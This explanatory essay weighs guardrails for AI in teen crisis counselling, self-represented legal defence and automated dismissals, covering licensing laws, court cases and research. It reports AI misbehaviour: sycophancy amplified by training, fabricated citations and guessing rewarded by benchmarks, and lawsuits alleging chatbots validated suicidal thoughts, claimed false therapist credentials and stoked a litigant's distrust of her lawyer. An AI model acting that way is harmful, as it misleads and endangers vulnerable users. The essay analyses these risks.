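# Guardrails for AI in consequential decisions, counselling of distressed teenagers and legal advocacy

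## What these three kinds of work demand, and what it means for AI to be beyond its expertise

AI systems now help employers, insurers, lenders and landlords decide whom to hire, dismiss, insure, lend to or house. Teenagers in distress confide in chatbots. Lawyers use chatbots to draft arguments for court, as do people who cannot afford a lawyer. A mistake in this work can take away someone's livelihood or home, or lead to their death, which is why law and custom have long placed duties on the humans who do it. A guardrail is any limit on what an AI system may do or how a company may deploy it, whether engineers build it into the product or a legislature, court or profession imposes it. Legislators, professional bodies and AI developers disagree about which guardrails these uses need and who should set them.

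Two kinds of software are involved, language models and scoring systems. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in reply to text. A scoring system takes data about a person and returns a number or a ranking that a manager or another program acts on. Scores are often used in consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially affect a person's access to work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits.

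The following three cases are invented. At one in the morning, a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot that she wants to die. Her parents are asleep and know nothing about it. A tenant has received an eviction complaint over two months' rent, which he withheld because the heating had failed. He has a few days to respond and no lawyer, so he asks a chatbot to write his defence. A warehouse worker loses her job after software that tracks how fast she scans parcels ranks her below a cut-off. The only reason given in her dismissal letter is "productivity".

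### What a human professional would owe them

A counsellor who received the girl's message would need to be skilled in working with suicidal adolescents, since professional codes require counsellors to stay within their training. The counsellor would also owe her confidentiality, but could break it if she were in serious danger, and the law generally requires counsellors to report suspected child abuse. A good counsellor explains these limits at the start. The girl's age complicates confidentiality because parents ordinarily consent to a child's treatment and can often see the record, though many American states let adolescents above a set age consent to some counselling alone. Telling her parents would let them lock away the pills, but she may say nothing to the counsellor if she expects them to hear everything.

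Once a client says she wants to die, the counsellor assesses the risk by asking directly whether she has a plan and the means to carry it out, how soon she might act, whether she has tried before, and who else is in the house. The counsellor uses the answers to decide whether a safety plan and an appointment are enough or whether somebody must come that night, which calls for a handover. A crisis referral directs a person at risk to a hotline, a clinician or another human who can act, and any chatbot can display a phone number. In a handover, the counsellor also stays in contact until someone else has taken charge.

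The tenant's lawyer would owe him competence too, including knowledge of the local rules on withheld rent and, above all, the filing deadline. The lawyer would also owe him confidentiality and loyalty, but lawyers have duties to the court that can conflict with a client's interests. They may not knowingly misstate fact or law, and American rules of conduct require them to disclose controlling precedent against their own side if the opponent has missed it. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for having made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. AI systems sometimes produce fabricated citations, which present nonexistent cases, statutes or quotations as real. Filing one breaks the lawyer's promise even if nobody meant to deceive, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for it. A tenant who represents himself signs his own filings, so he is responsible for the chatbot's errors in them.

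The warehouse manager has no comparable code to follow. In most of the United States, a private employer may dismiss a worker without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not an unlawful one, such as discrimination. Union contracts and public employment rules usually require more. An American lender who refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons, at least on request. European data protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and ask for a human to review them.

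Reasons and appeal matter because a score can rest on bad data. Suppose the worker's scanner was faulty for a week, or the software counted her approved medical leave as idle time. If the only reason she is given is "productivity", she has no specific claim to contradict. An appeal helps only if it leads to full human review, in which a person with the power to change the result examines the output rather than just signing the score and forwarding it.

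### What a licence adds

Lawyers and most counsellors need a licence, but managers who dismiss people do not. A licence means that a public body has authorised someone to practise and can discipline or bar them.

Entering these professions requires a degree, usually an examination, and for counsellors a long period of supervised practice. The licence defines a scope of practice, and the law makes some tasks within it reserved work, which only licensed people may perform. A board or court can suspend or expel members who break the rules. A client can also sue for malpractice, and wins by showing that the professional owed a duty, fell below the ordinary standard of skill and caused harm as a result. These safeguards don't guarantee good work, but they mean that someone checked the practitioner beforehand and that someone can be made to pay damages or stop practising afterwards.

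Some of these parts would transfer to software more easily than others. A regulator can give a model an exam, and can withdraw a product roughly as a board withdraws a licence. A court can order a company to pay damages. But a bar exam tests only a small part of the law, and examiners infer from the result how well a candidate would handle the rest. They can do this because human abilities tend to occur together, so a candidate who writes a sound essay on eviction law will seldom invent a statute the next day. The inference is much weaker for language models because of how they produce text.

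### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually at random, weighted by probability, then appends it and repeats the step. Engineers shape those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of text well. In post-training, they adjust it further to favour answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. Many products now add a search step that puts retrieved documents into the model's input. But the basic procedure doesn't check sentences against the facts unless a developer adds a check or training has led the model to run one.

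In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace fabrication to both stages. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model can learn spelling from patterns shared across words, but birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular date can rely only on the general form of a date.

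Kalai and colleagues' proof starts from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. A model that generates text has to solve this task implicitly for every sentence it might produce. They show that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus some correction terms. This implies a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every training document is accurate. The volume and page number of a court decision look like facts of the same sort.

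Post-training could teach models to hold back when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the answer was more likely right than wrong.

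How far engineers can reduce fabrication is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of such errors on every possible input, which would make management and disclosure the practical goal. The proof still leaves room for improvement. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so the open question is how often a model answers when it should not. The same review cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Developers therefore seem able to train systems to abstain, which means declining to answer or referring the user to someone else when an answer is likely to be wrong.

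The tendency to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, has a different origin. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when post-training makes it worse. A separate model first learns from human comparisons to assign a reward $r(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training then shifts the language model towards high-reward answers. In the idealised case the new probabilities are

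$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes. Now take only prompts in which the user believes something false. Under a gentle push, agreement rises if answers that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. The effect nearly disappears where the earlier model almost always corrected the user anyway.

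Much therefore depends on whether human raters favour agreement, which they do less than this story might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. For each collection, the researchers subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a set Anthropic gathered from crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the preference was for agreement where it was appropriate. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, however, the gap reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and fell slightly below zero in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement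 seems to depend heavily on who rates the answers and what instructions they receive.

The larger effect came after training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This matters for the girl, whose chatbot may have months of her low moods stored in memory. They tested single replies to synthetic personas, so the figure doesn't measure what happens over a long night of conversation. Commercial pressure may not correct the problem, since people like being agreed with. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an earlier finding that sycophantic AI made users more confident in their own position and less willing to repair relationships. For a teenager who has concluded that nobody would miss her, the dangerous error is a warm, fluent reply that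 accepts the premise, which a fact-checker would not catch.

### Three meanings of "beyond its expertise"

People who say that a task is beyond an AI system's expertise can mean different things. They may mean that the system is incompetent, in that it often fails at the task. They may mean that it is overconfident, in that it gives no reliable sign of when it is failing. Or they may mean that it is unaccountable, in that it might do the task well but cannot hold the duties that come with the work or answer for the result. In practice, a system can have one of these problems without the others, and a guardrail that deals with one can leave the others unsolved.

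*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, that measures incompetence and overconfidence separately. The test has 6,000 short questions in six fields, including law and health, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Models have no search tool and are told to answer only if confident. The firm reports the share of questions a model gets right and, separately, a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. This rate measures guessing, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong.

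GPT-6.2 Astra had exactly that rate at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. It also answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it was overconfident but competent relative to its rivals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was less competent but rarely overconfident. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, puts Argon's hallucination rate at 4%, and its figures imply that Argon answered only about 48% of the questions correctly.

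The table shows the difference as counts, which are easier to judge. They are calculated from the accuracy figures and scores in the October article and on the firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | about 12 | about 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | about 5 | about 37 |
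| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | about 2 | about 50 |

Whether Fable or Argon would serve the tenant better depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer does. The firm's own score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right one is good. Fable leads Argon on that score by 67 to 46. If a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good, Argon is the better choice. An invented precedent in an eviction defence might well be that harmful, since it can discredit the true parts of the filing. But a tenant with no lawyer is also harmed by getting no answer, especially with a deadline a few days off, and an abstention is worth much more to him if it comes with the number of a legal aid office.

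These figures come from hard questions answered without search, so they are a poor guide to the error rate of a legal product that looks cases up, and they don't measure skill in a crisis conversation. They also change quickly between models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on an earlier version of the test the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor 59%. Developers can evidently change how often a model guesses, but an upgrade can undo some of the gain, so approval based on such a test holds only for the version tested.

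A criminal case in New York shows that unaccountability is a separate matter. Bradley Heppner had used Claude to prepare for talks with his lawyers, and FBI agents found 31 documents from those exchanges on devices they seized, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026). In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that the government could inspect them. Neither attorney-client privilege, which shields confidential communications between client and lawyer, nor the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, protected the exchanges. *No Privilege for AI*, a post on the legal blog Day on Torts, explains that privilege requires communication between client and lawyer. Heppner's lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

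The quality of Claude's answers had no bearing on that. A lawyer's analysis would have stayed private even if it had been worse than Claude's. Bloomberg Government suggests that businesses set up legal chatbots as agents of counsel and have counsel oversee them, which would bring in a person who holds the duty. The tenant has no counsel to do this. Unlike Heppner, he is preparing his own case, and the ruling does not settle whether his chats would stay private.

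The worker's case involves all three problems. Her score may be wrong because the scanner was faulty, and the number comes with no indication of its uncertainty. Even if the score were accurate, someone would still have to hear her appeal.

### The guardrails on offer, and five positions

Guardrails fall into six broad kinds. A ban keeps AI out of a task or forbids a claim about the AI. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that Tennessee and Idaho now prohibit chatbots from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals. A human-decision rule lets the system contribute but requires a person to make the final decision. Prior testing makes a system's release depend on its test results. Liability lets injured people sue afterwards. Disclosure tells users that they are dealing with a machine, or tells a worker that a score counted against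 her. Product safeguards, such as abstention, crisis referral and links to sources, are built into the software.

Testing is the natural safeguard against incompetence, provided someone repeats it after each upgrade. Overconfidence requires abstention or a human who checks every answer, because the answers don't show which ones need checking. Better engineering cannot fix unaccountability, which requires a rule that makes a person or company responsible for the output.

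The main positions in the debate differ over which parts of the licence should carry over to machines, and over who should stand behind the work:

1. Reserve the work: only licensed people should counsel teenagers in crisis or argue a client's case, and an accountable human should make consequential decisions, because a public body or a court can hold them to their duties.
2. Let AI assist: the system may draft, summarise and recommend, but a named human must decide and must answer for the decision.
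3. Test and approve: a system may do the work once a body that did not build it has checked it against a stated standard.
4. Make developers liable: companies may release these systems without prior approval, but they owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others, and must pay when they breach it.
5. Keep access wide: people should be free to use these tools, with clear disclosure and built-in safeguards, because for many of them the realistic alternative is no help at all.

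## The case for reserving the work to licensed people

Supporters of reserving counselling and legal advocacy to licensed people argue that the work requires judgement and enforceable duties. An AI system, they say, can hold no duty and has no licence to lose. Clients can't make up for this by choosing carefully, because someone in distress or in the middle of a lawsuit will struggle to tell good help from bad. Supporters conclude that the law should let only licensed people do the work.

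In August 2025, just after Illinois's law took effect, Mario Treto Jr., who heads the state department that licenses therapists, said that people deserved care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs". Barbara Hernandez, a state legislator quoted in Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), compared therapy chatbots to fake doctors. She argued that if someone who pretended to have medical training diagnosed a patient's stomach pain, everyone would expect serious consequences, and that mental health patients should be able to expect the same.

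Professional associations in California have defended the individual premises at more length in a letter reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill the associations sponsored. They wrote that AI tools lack "the training, clinical judgment, ethical accountability" of a clinician and cannot reliably recognise a crisis. The claim about crises concerns performance, so better software could make it false, but the objection about accountability would still hold however much the software improved.

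The analysis addresses the client's inability to judge by quoting a 2024 letter from the American Psychological Association to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The association warned that chatbots which sound human lead people to trust bad advice. It argued that the ban on unqualified people calling themselves psychologists should cover chatbots too, since "the fundamental purpose of professional licensing is consumer protection". Sycophancy strengthens the premise that clients cannot judge the help they get, because if people like being agreed with, a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that a chatbot helped her. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, includes a complaint from Joy Alafia, who directs California's association of family therapists, that chatbots may "simply provide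 validation" where a client needs guidance.

The step about duties is the easiest to dispute. A chatbot has no duties to anyone, but the company that runs it can have many, and a court can make the company pay damages. Those who would reserve the work can reply that a lawsuit comes after the harm and takes years, and that a large company can treat damages as a cost of business. They can add that a therapist who dismisses a suicide threat risks her own career, while nobody taking part in a chatbot conversation has a career at stake. This difference is real, but it supports having an accountable person close to the work more directly than it supports having that person do all of it.

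### What the therapy laws forbid

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars companies and anyone else from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and the analysis of anonymised data, but they remain fully responsible for what it produces. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use.

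Professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The ban on detecting emotions or mental states has no exception for output that a professional reviews, so a therapist who used software to flag messages suggesting suicidal intent would apparently break the law even if she read every flag herself.

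The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. It can investigate, hold a hearing and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm. The Act gives injured clients no new right to sue. It exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience of mental illness or addiction, and public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Illinois therefore lets unlicensed people, such as a pastor or a recovered addict, help someone in distress, provided they don't present that help as treatment.

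Nevada's AB 406, also from 2025, regulates the product itself more closely. A company may not claim that its AI system can provide mental health care, and it may not program the system to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health can seek up to $15,000 per violation. The law also stops public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. That rule should be easier to enforce than the rest because a school, unlike a teenager using AI on a phone, is a known buyer with a contract on file.

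Colorado's HB26-1195 and laws in Maine and Vermont also restrict AI in therapy. Vermont exempts approved research, but Illinois does not, so a university that tested a therapy chatbot on patients in Illinois, as a Dartmouth team did elsewhere with Therabot, might be offering unlicensed therapy. If the law blocks such trials, the state cannot find out whether it should lift its ban.

Tennessee forbids much less. It bans chatbots from posing as qualified professionals but does not restrict the conversation itself. In 2025, California's AB 489 similarly extended the protection of professional titles to AI products and their advertising. These rules address complaints like the one brought after Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024. His mother alleges that a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI told him it had been a licensed therapist since 1999.

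### California's bill and the veto

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 would have brought the Illinois approach to California under the same title. Padilla summed up the bill by saying that AI could be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself". The state associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health agencies sponsored it, along with a health workers' union.

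That idea was hard to put into statutory language. An earlier version defined the "use of artificial intelligence" as help with paperwork and similar support, and restricted only that use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that this implied no restriction on a company that handed psychotherapy over to AI entirely. Padilla agreed to rewrite the provision. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, differs from the Illinois Act in several ways.

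| | Illinois Act (in force) | California SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic conversation by AI | Forbidden | Forbidden without licensed review and approval, unless the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the tool for it and the tool meets federal health privacy law |
| Treatment plans drafted by AI | Allowed after licensed review | Allowed after licensed review |
| Detecting emotions | Forbidden | Allowed with licensed review |
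| Deciding who needs therapy, and how urgently | No specific rule | Allowed with licensed review |
| Tool that an employer requires | Professional fully responsible | Employer responsible for lawful deployment; professional protected from discipline for features outside their control |
| Enforcement | State department, up to $10,000 per violation | Licensing boards, using injunctions and their existing powers |

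SB 903 also defined therapy more narrowly than the Illinois law does. Illinois covers services meant to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health, and almost any supportive conversation might improve it. The California bill covered only diagnosing or treating a disorder, and it excluded general wellness guidance.

The state's hospital and medical associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that existing licensing law already made psychotherapy by AI illegal, so the new ban would only add confusion. They also said the bill would hamper tools that direct patients to the right care. Padilla made some concessions in the final version, which let software administer a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a clinician, but not use the score to judge how urgently the person needed help. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, a licensing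 board, took the position "support if amended", according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the July version.

The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. Newsom invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement without all of the bill's requirements.

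He objected to how much licensed review clinics would need; he was not defending AI therapists. He also signed AB 1979, which stops AI in health facilities from independently performing functions reserved to licensed clinicians. Earlier in September he had signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. California therefore still reserves clinical work in health facilities to licensed people and restricts the use of professional titles everywhere, but it lacks Illinois's detailed rules for therapists' own use of AI.

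### Software and the unauthorised practice of law

American states banned the unauthorised practice of law long before chatbots existed, and state bars, attorneys general and courts enforce the ban. Definitions vary, but many courts distinguish general legal information, which anyone may publish, from advice that applies the law to one person's facts. A guidebook on eviction is lawful, for example, but a person normally needs a licence to tell a tenant that his broken heating gives him a defence and to draft that defence for him.

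Courts have applied this distinction to software for decades. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from a user's answers, amounted to unauthorised practice of law. Texas legislators responded within months by exempting software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then threw out the ruling. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the seller of a bankruptcy website because his program worked out which legal exemptions a debtor should claim, rather than only recording the debtor's answers.

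A modern chatbot does much more than either program. A company whose model chooses the tenant's defences and writes them up could be practising law under the reasoning in *Reynoso*, though a prominent disclaimer might be enough to protect it under the Texas exemption.

In the best-known federal case, the FTC accused DoNotPay of deceptive advertising and did not address whether only licensed people should do legal work. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check its work. Under an order that the FTC made final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers, and may not claim to match a lawyer without evidence. The order would not have stopped DoNotPay if it could have proved its claim,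 so the case supports testing these systems more than reserving the work for licensed people.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, accusing it of practising law without a licence, interfering with a settlement and abusing the court process. A woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer and later doubted her lawyer's advice. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her doubts, after which she dismissed the lawyer, tried to reopen the case and used the chatbot to produce many filings that Nippon had to answer. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

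The suit is unusual because the client's opponent brought it and claims the injury, while advocates of licensing usually speak of protecting clients. Rules on legal practice also protect opponents and courts, since a lawyer who files groundless motions risks sanctions. But the woman was entitled to represent herself and to file bad motions without any help. To win on this theory, Nippon would have to show that OpenAI acted as her lawyer and that she was more than a litigant using a tool.

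### The chatbots that never claim to be therapists

Therapy laws most affect companies that say they offer therapy. After the Illinois law took effect, the Associated Press reported that people there who downloaded Ash, a mental health support app, got a message saying that the state had banned it while leaving other chatbots "free to cause harm". Another app, Earkick, began calling its product a "chatbot for self care" instead of an "empathetic AI counselor", but neither change gave anyone in Illinois a human therapist.

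Licensing laws are harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a therapist, so a title rule like Tennessee's would rarely apply to it. The Illinois ban on providing therapy might cover a chatbot that leads a user through a course of treatment, but the company would answer that it offers a general tool. Many chats include the "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" that the Act counts as therapeutic communication, but the definition covers only "a clinical or professional setting", which a user's bedroom is not.

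Adam Raine's parents allege in a lawsuit over his death that ChatGPT validated the 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Those allegations don't depend on ChatGPT having called itself a therapist, so if they are true, a ban on false titles would not have protected him.

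Supporters of reserved work could respond by regulating what a chatbot does, whatever its maker calls it. Nevada's ban on programming a system to provide professional care is a step toward this. But a rule based on function has to separate treatment from comfort, and the same sentence can be either. If legislators define treatment broadly, a company may instruct its model to drop the subject whenever a user sounds sad. Companies will design their products to avoid a narrow definition. A more workable rule would require a handover to a person only when there are clear signs of danger, though it would concede most ordinary emotional conversation to chatbots.

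### Whether a state may license talk

Therapy and legal advice consist largely of words, so American rules that reserve them for licensed people must also comply with the First Amendment. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who uses only conversation, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning therapy that aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment that happened to consist of speech. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Chiles, 8 to 1. The majority held that the ban, as applied to her conversations, discriminated by viewpoint because it let a counsellor affirm a client's identity but not help the client try to change it. The Court sent the case back for lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

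The decision weakens one defence of the AI therapy laws, that talk becomes conduct once a state labels it treatment. It doesn't invalidate the laws themselves. The Illinois law governs who conducts therapy, without favouring any viewpoint on what a therapist may tell a client. In a separate opinion, Justice Elena Kagan treated viewpoint-neutral rules on therapists' speech as a different and harder question.

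A case about legal advice suggests how courts might answer it. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train people who were not lawyers to advise New Yorkers sued over debts. In September 2025, before *Chiles*, a federal appeals court agreed that New York's practice rules restricted the advisers' speech, but held that they did so regardless of its content. The state therefore had to meet only an intermediate test, under which a rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. AI laws could pass such a test if states show that the risk is real and that a lighter rule would not be enough. It is also unclear how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected at an early stage of the Setzer case.

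Rules on who may use a professional title are the easiest to defend in court, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. They are also the easiest for a general-purpose chatbot to satisfy, because it only has to avoid claiming the title. A state that wants its rules to cover harmful conversations has to regulate more speech and accept more legal risk.

### The girl, the tenant and the warehouse worker

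For the 15-year-old, reserving the work would mean that the chatbot gets her to a person instead of counselling her. SB 903 expressly let AI recommend that someone with serious mental health concerns talk to a licensed professional, but she is unlikely to find one at one in the morning. According to Padilla's own press release, nearly a third of Californians live in areas without enough mental health providers. She could reach 988, the American crisis line, but many of the people who answer it are trained staff or volunteers without a clinical licence. They have supervision, a protocol and the ability to send help, which matter more to her that night than a licence. A rule requiring the chatbot to connect her to such a person would help her more than a rule forbidding it to call itself a therapist. If her school had supplied the chatbot as a substitute counsellor, Nevada's law would have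 stopped the school.

Reserving legal work to licensed people entitles the tenant to a lawyer's skill but doesn't provide him with a lawyer. He may defend himself, and nobody would prosecute him for using a chatbot. But a strict reading of the rules on legal practice would require the chatbot's developer to withhold the specific advice he needs and offer general information and a legal aid number instead. That protects him from advice that is confident and wrong, but he may miss his deadline. States can reduce this tradeoff by licensing more people. Utah, for instance, licenses paralegals to handle some eviction cases without a lawyer, so tenants can get help from an accountable person at lower cost. The case for excluding software is weaker in states that have not taken a similar step.

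The argument helps the warehouse worker least, since her manager has no licence to lose. Only the demand that an accountable human make the decision applies to her case. California adopted a version of that demand in SB 947, which Newsom signed on the day he vetoed SB 903. WilmerHale describes SB 947 as a ban on employers relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The law would entitle her to a human decision-maker, but that person may have only the score to go on.

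## The case for letting AI assist while a named human decides

Many people who would not ban AI from consequential work think it may inform a decision, but that an identifiable human must make the decision, be free to depart from the AI's output, and answer for the result. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of California's bill on automated dismissals, quotes the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, as saying that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans".

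### Why a person should decide

The case usually starts with accountability. A manager who signs a dismissal knows that a court can question her under oath and her employer can discipline her. But a company may appoint someone to take the blame without giving them the time or authority to decide. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. The person held responsible for a result therefore needs the power to change it.

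Supporters also say that an employer owes a dismissed worker reasons, and that a score is a poor substitute. An engineer may be able to show which inputs lowered the warehouse worker's score, but that doesn't explain why she should lose her job over it. Somebody chose the cut-off and decided that falling below it was grounds for dismissal, and only a person with that authority can defend those choices or make an exception.

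A person can also find out facts that the software never received, which matters even when the software is accurate. The committee's analysis describes cameras that a company put in its delivery vans to rate drivers' safety. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some missed out on a bonus. Software that reads the warehouse worker's scan times might flag an odd week, but those times would not show that a manager had approved her medical leave, whereas a person could ask her. This argument weakens as companies link their data, since the employer could connect its leave records to the software, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might excuse a bad week.

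### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

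Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies are tempted to add an employee who approves everything. European regulators say in their guidance that a decision still falls under Article 22 if human involvement is only token. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to Uber, which had cut drivers off from its app after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

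In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only an outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. Without the court's interpretation, she would have had nobody to ask, since SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender did not know how the score was calculated. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies productivity scores to European warehouses could owe workers an explanation if managers rely heavily on the scores.

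In 2025, in a case about the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that the explanation must describe, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad American law on AI in consequential decisions, but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law in May 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

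*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami, lists the duties that the state dropped. Companies no longer have to take care to prevent discrimination by their AI systems, assess the systems' impact every year or run a risk management programme. These duties would have made companies look for problems before anyone complained. The 2024 Act would also have required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision. It already provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible, and the new law kept that idea.

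The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* first requires an employer to disclose that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent public posting. If the software "materially influences" a decision that goes against someone, the employer must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language within 30 days. The employer must also explain how to get more information, including the software's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used.

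The person can then have factual errors in the data corrected, but the law does not require anyone to correct a score or a prediction. They can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained in how to review and have the authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. To do this, they must have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind the result.

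Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Levi and Ghaemmaghami put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time post. With so little staff, the state will probably depend on complaints, and a worker can complain only if she knows that software played a part.

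### California's law on dismissal and discipline

California's SB 947 brings the human in earlier, before the employer acts on the score. It applies from 1 July 2027, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* called it the first such law in the nation. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the requirements depend on how much the employer relies on the software. An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, and one that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. If the score is a lesser factor, the law requires neither corroboration nor notice to the worker.

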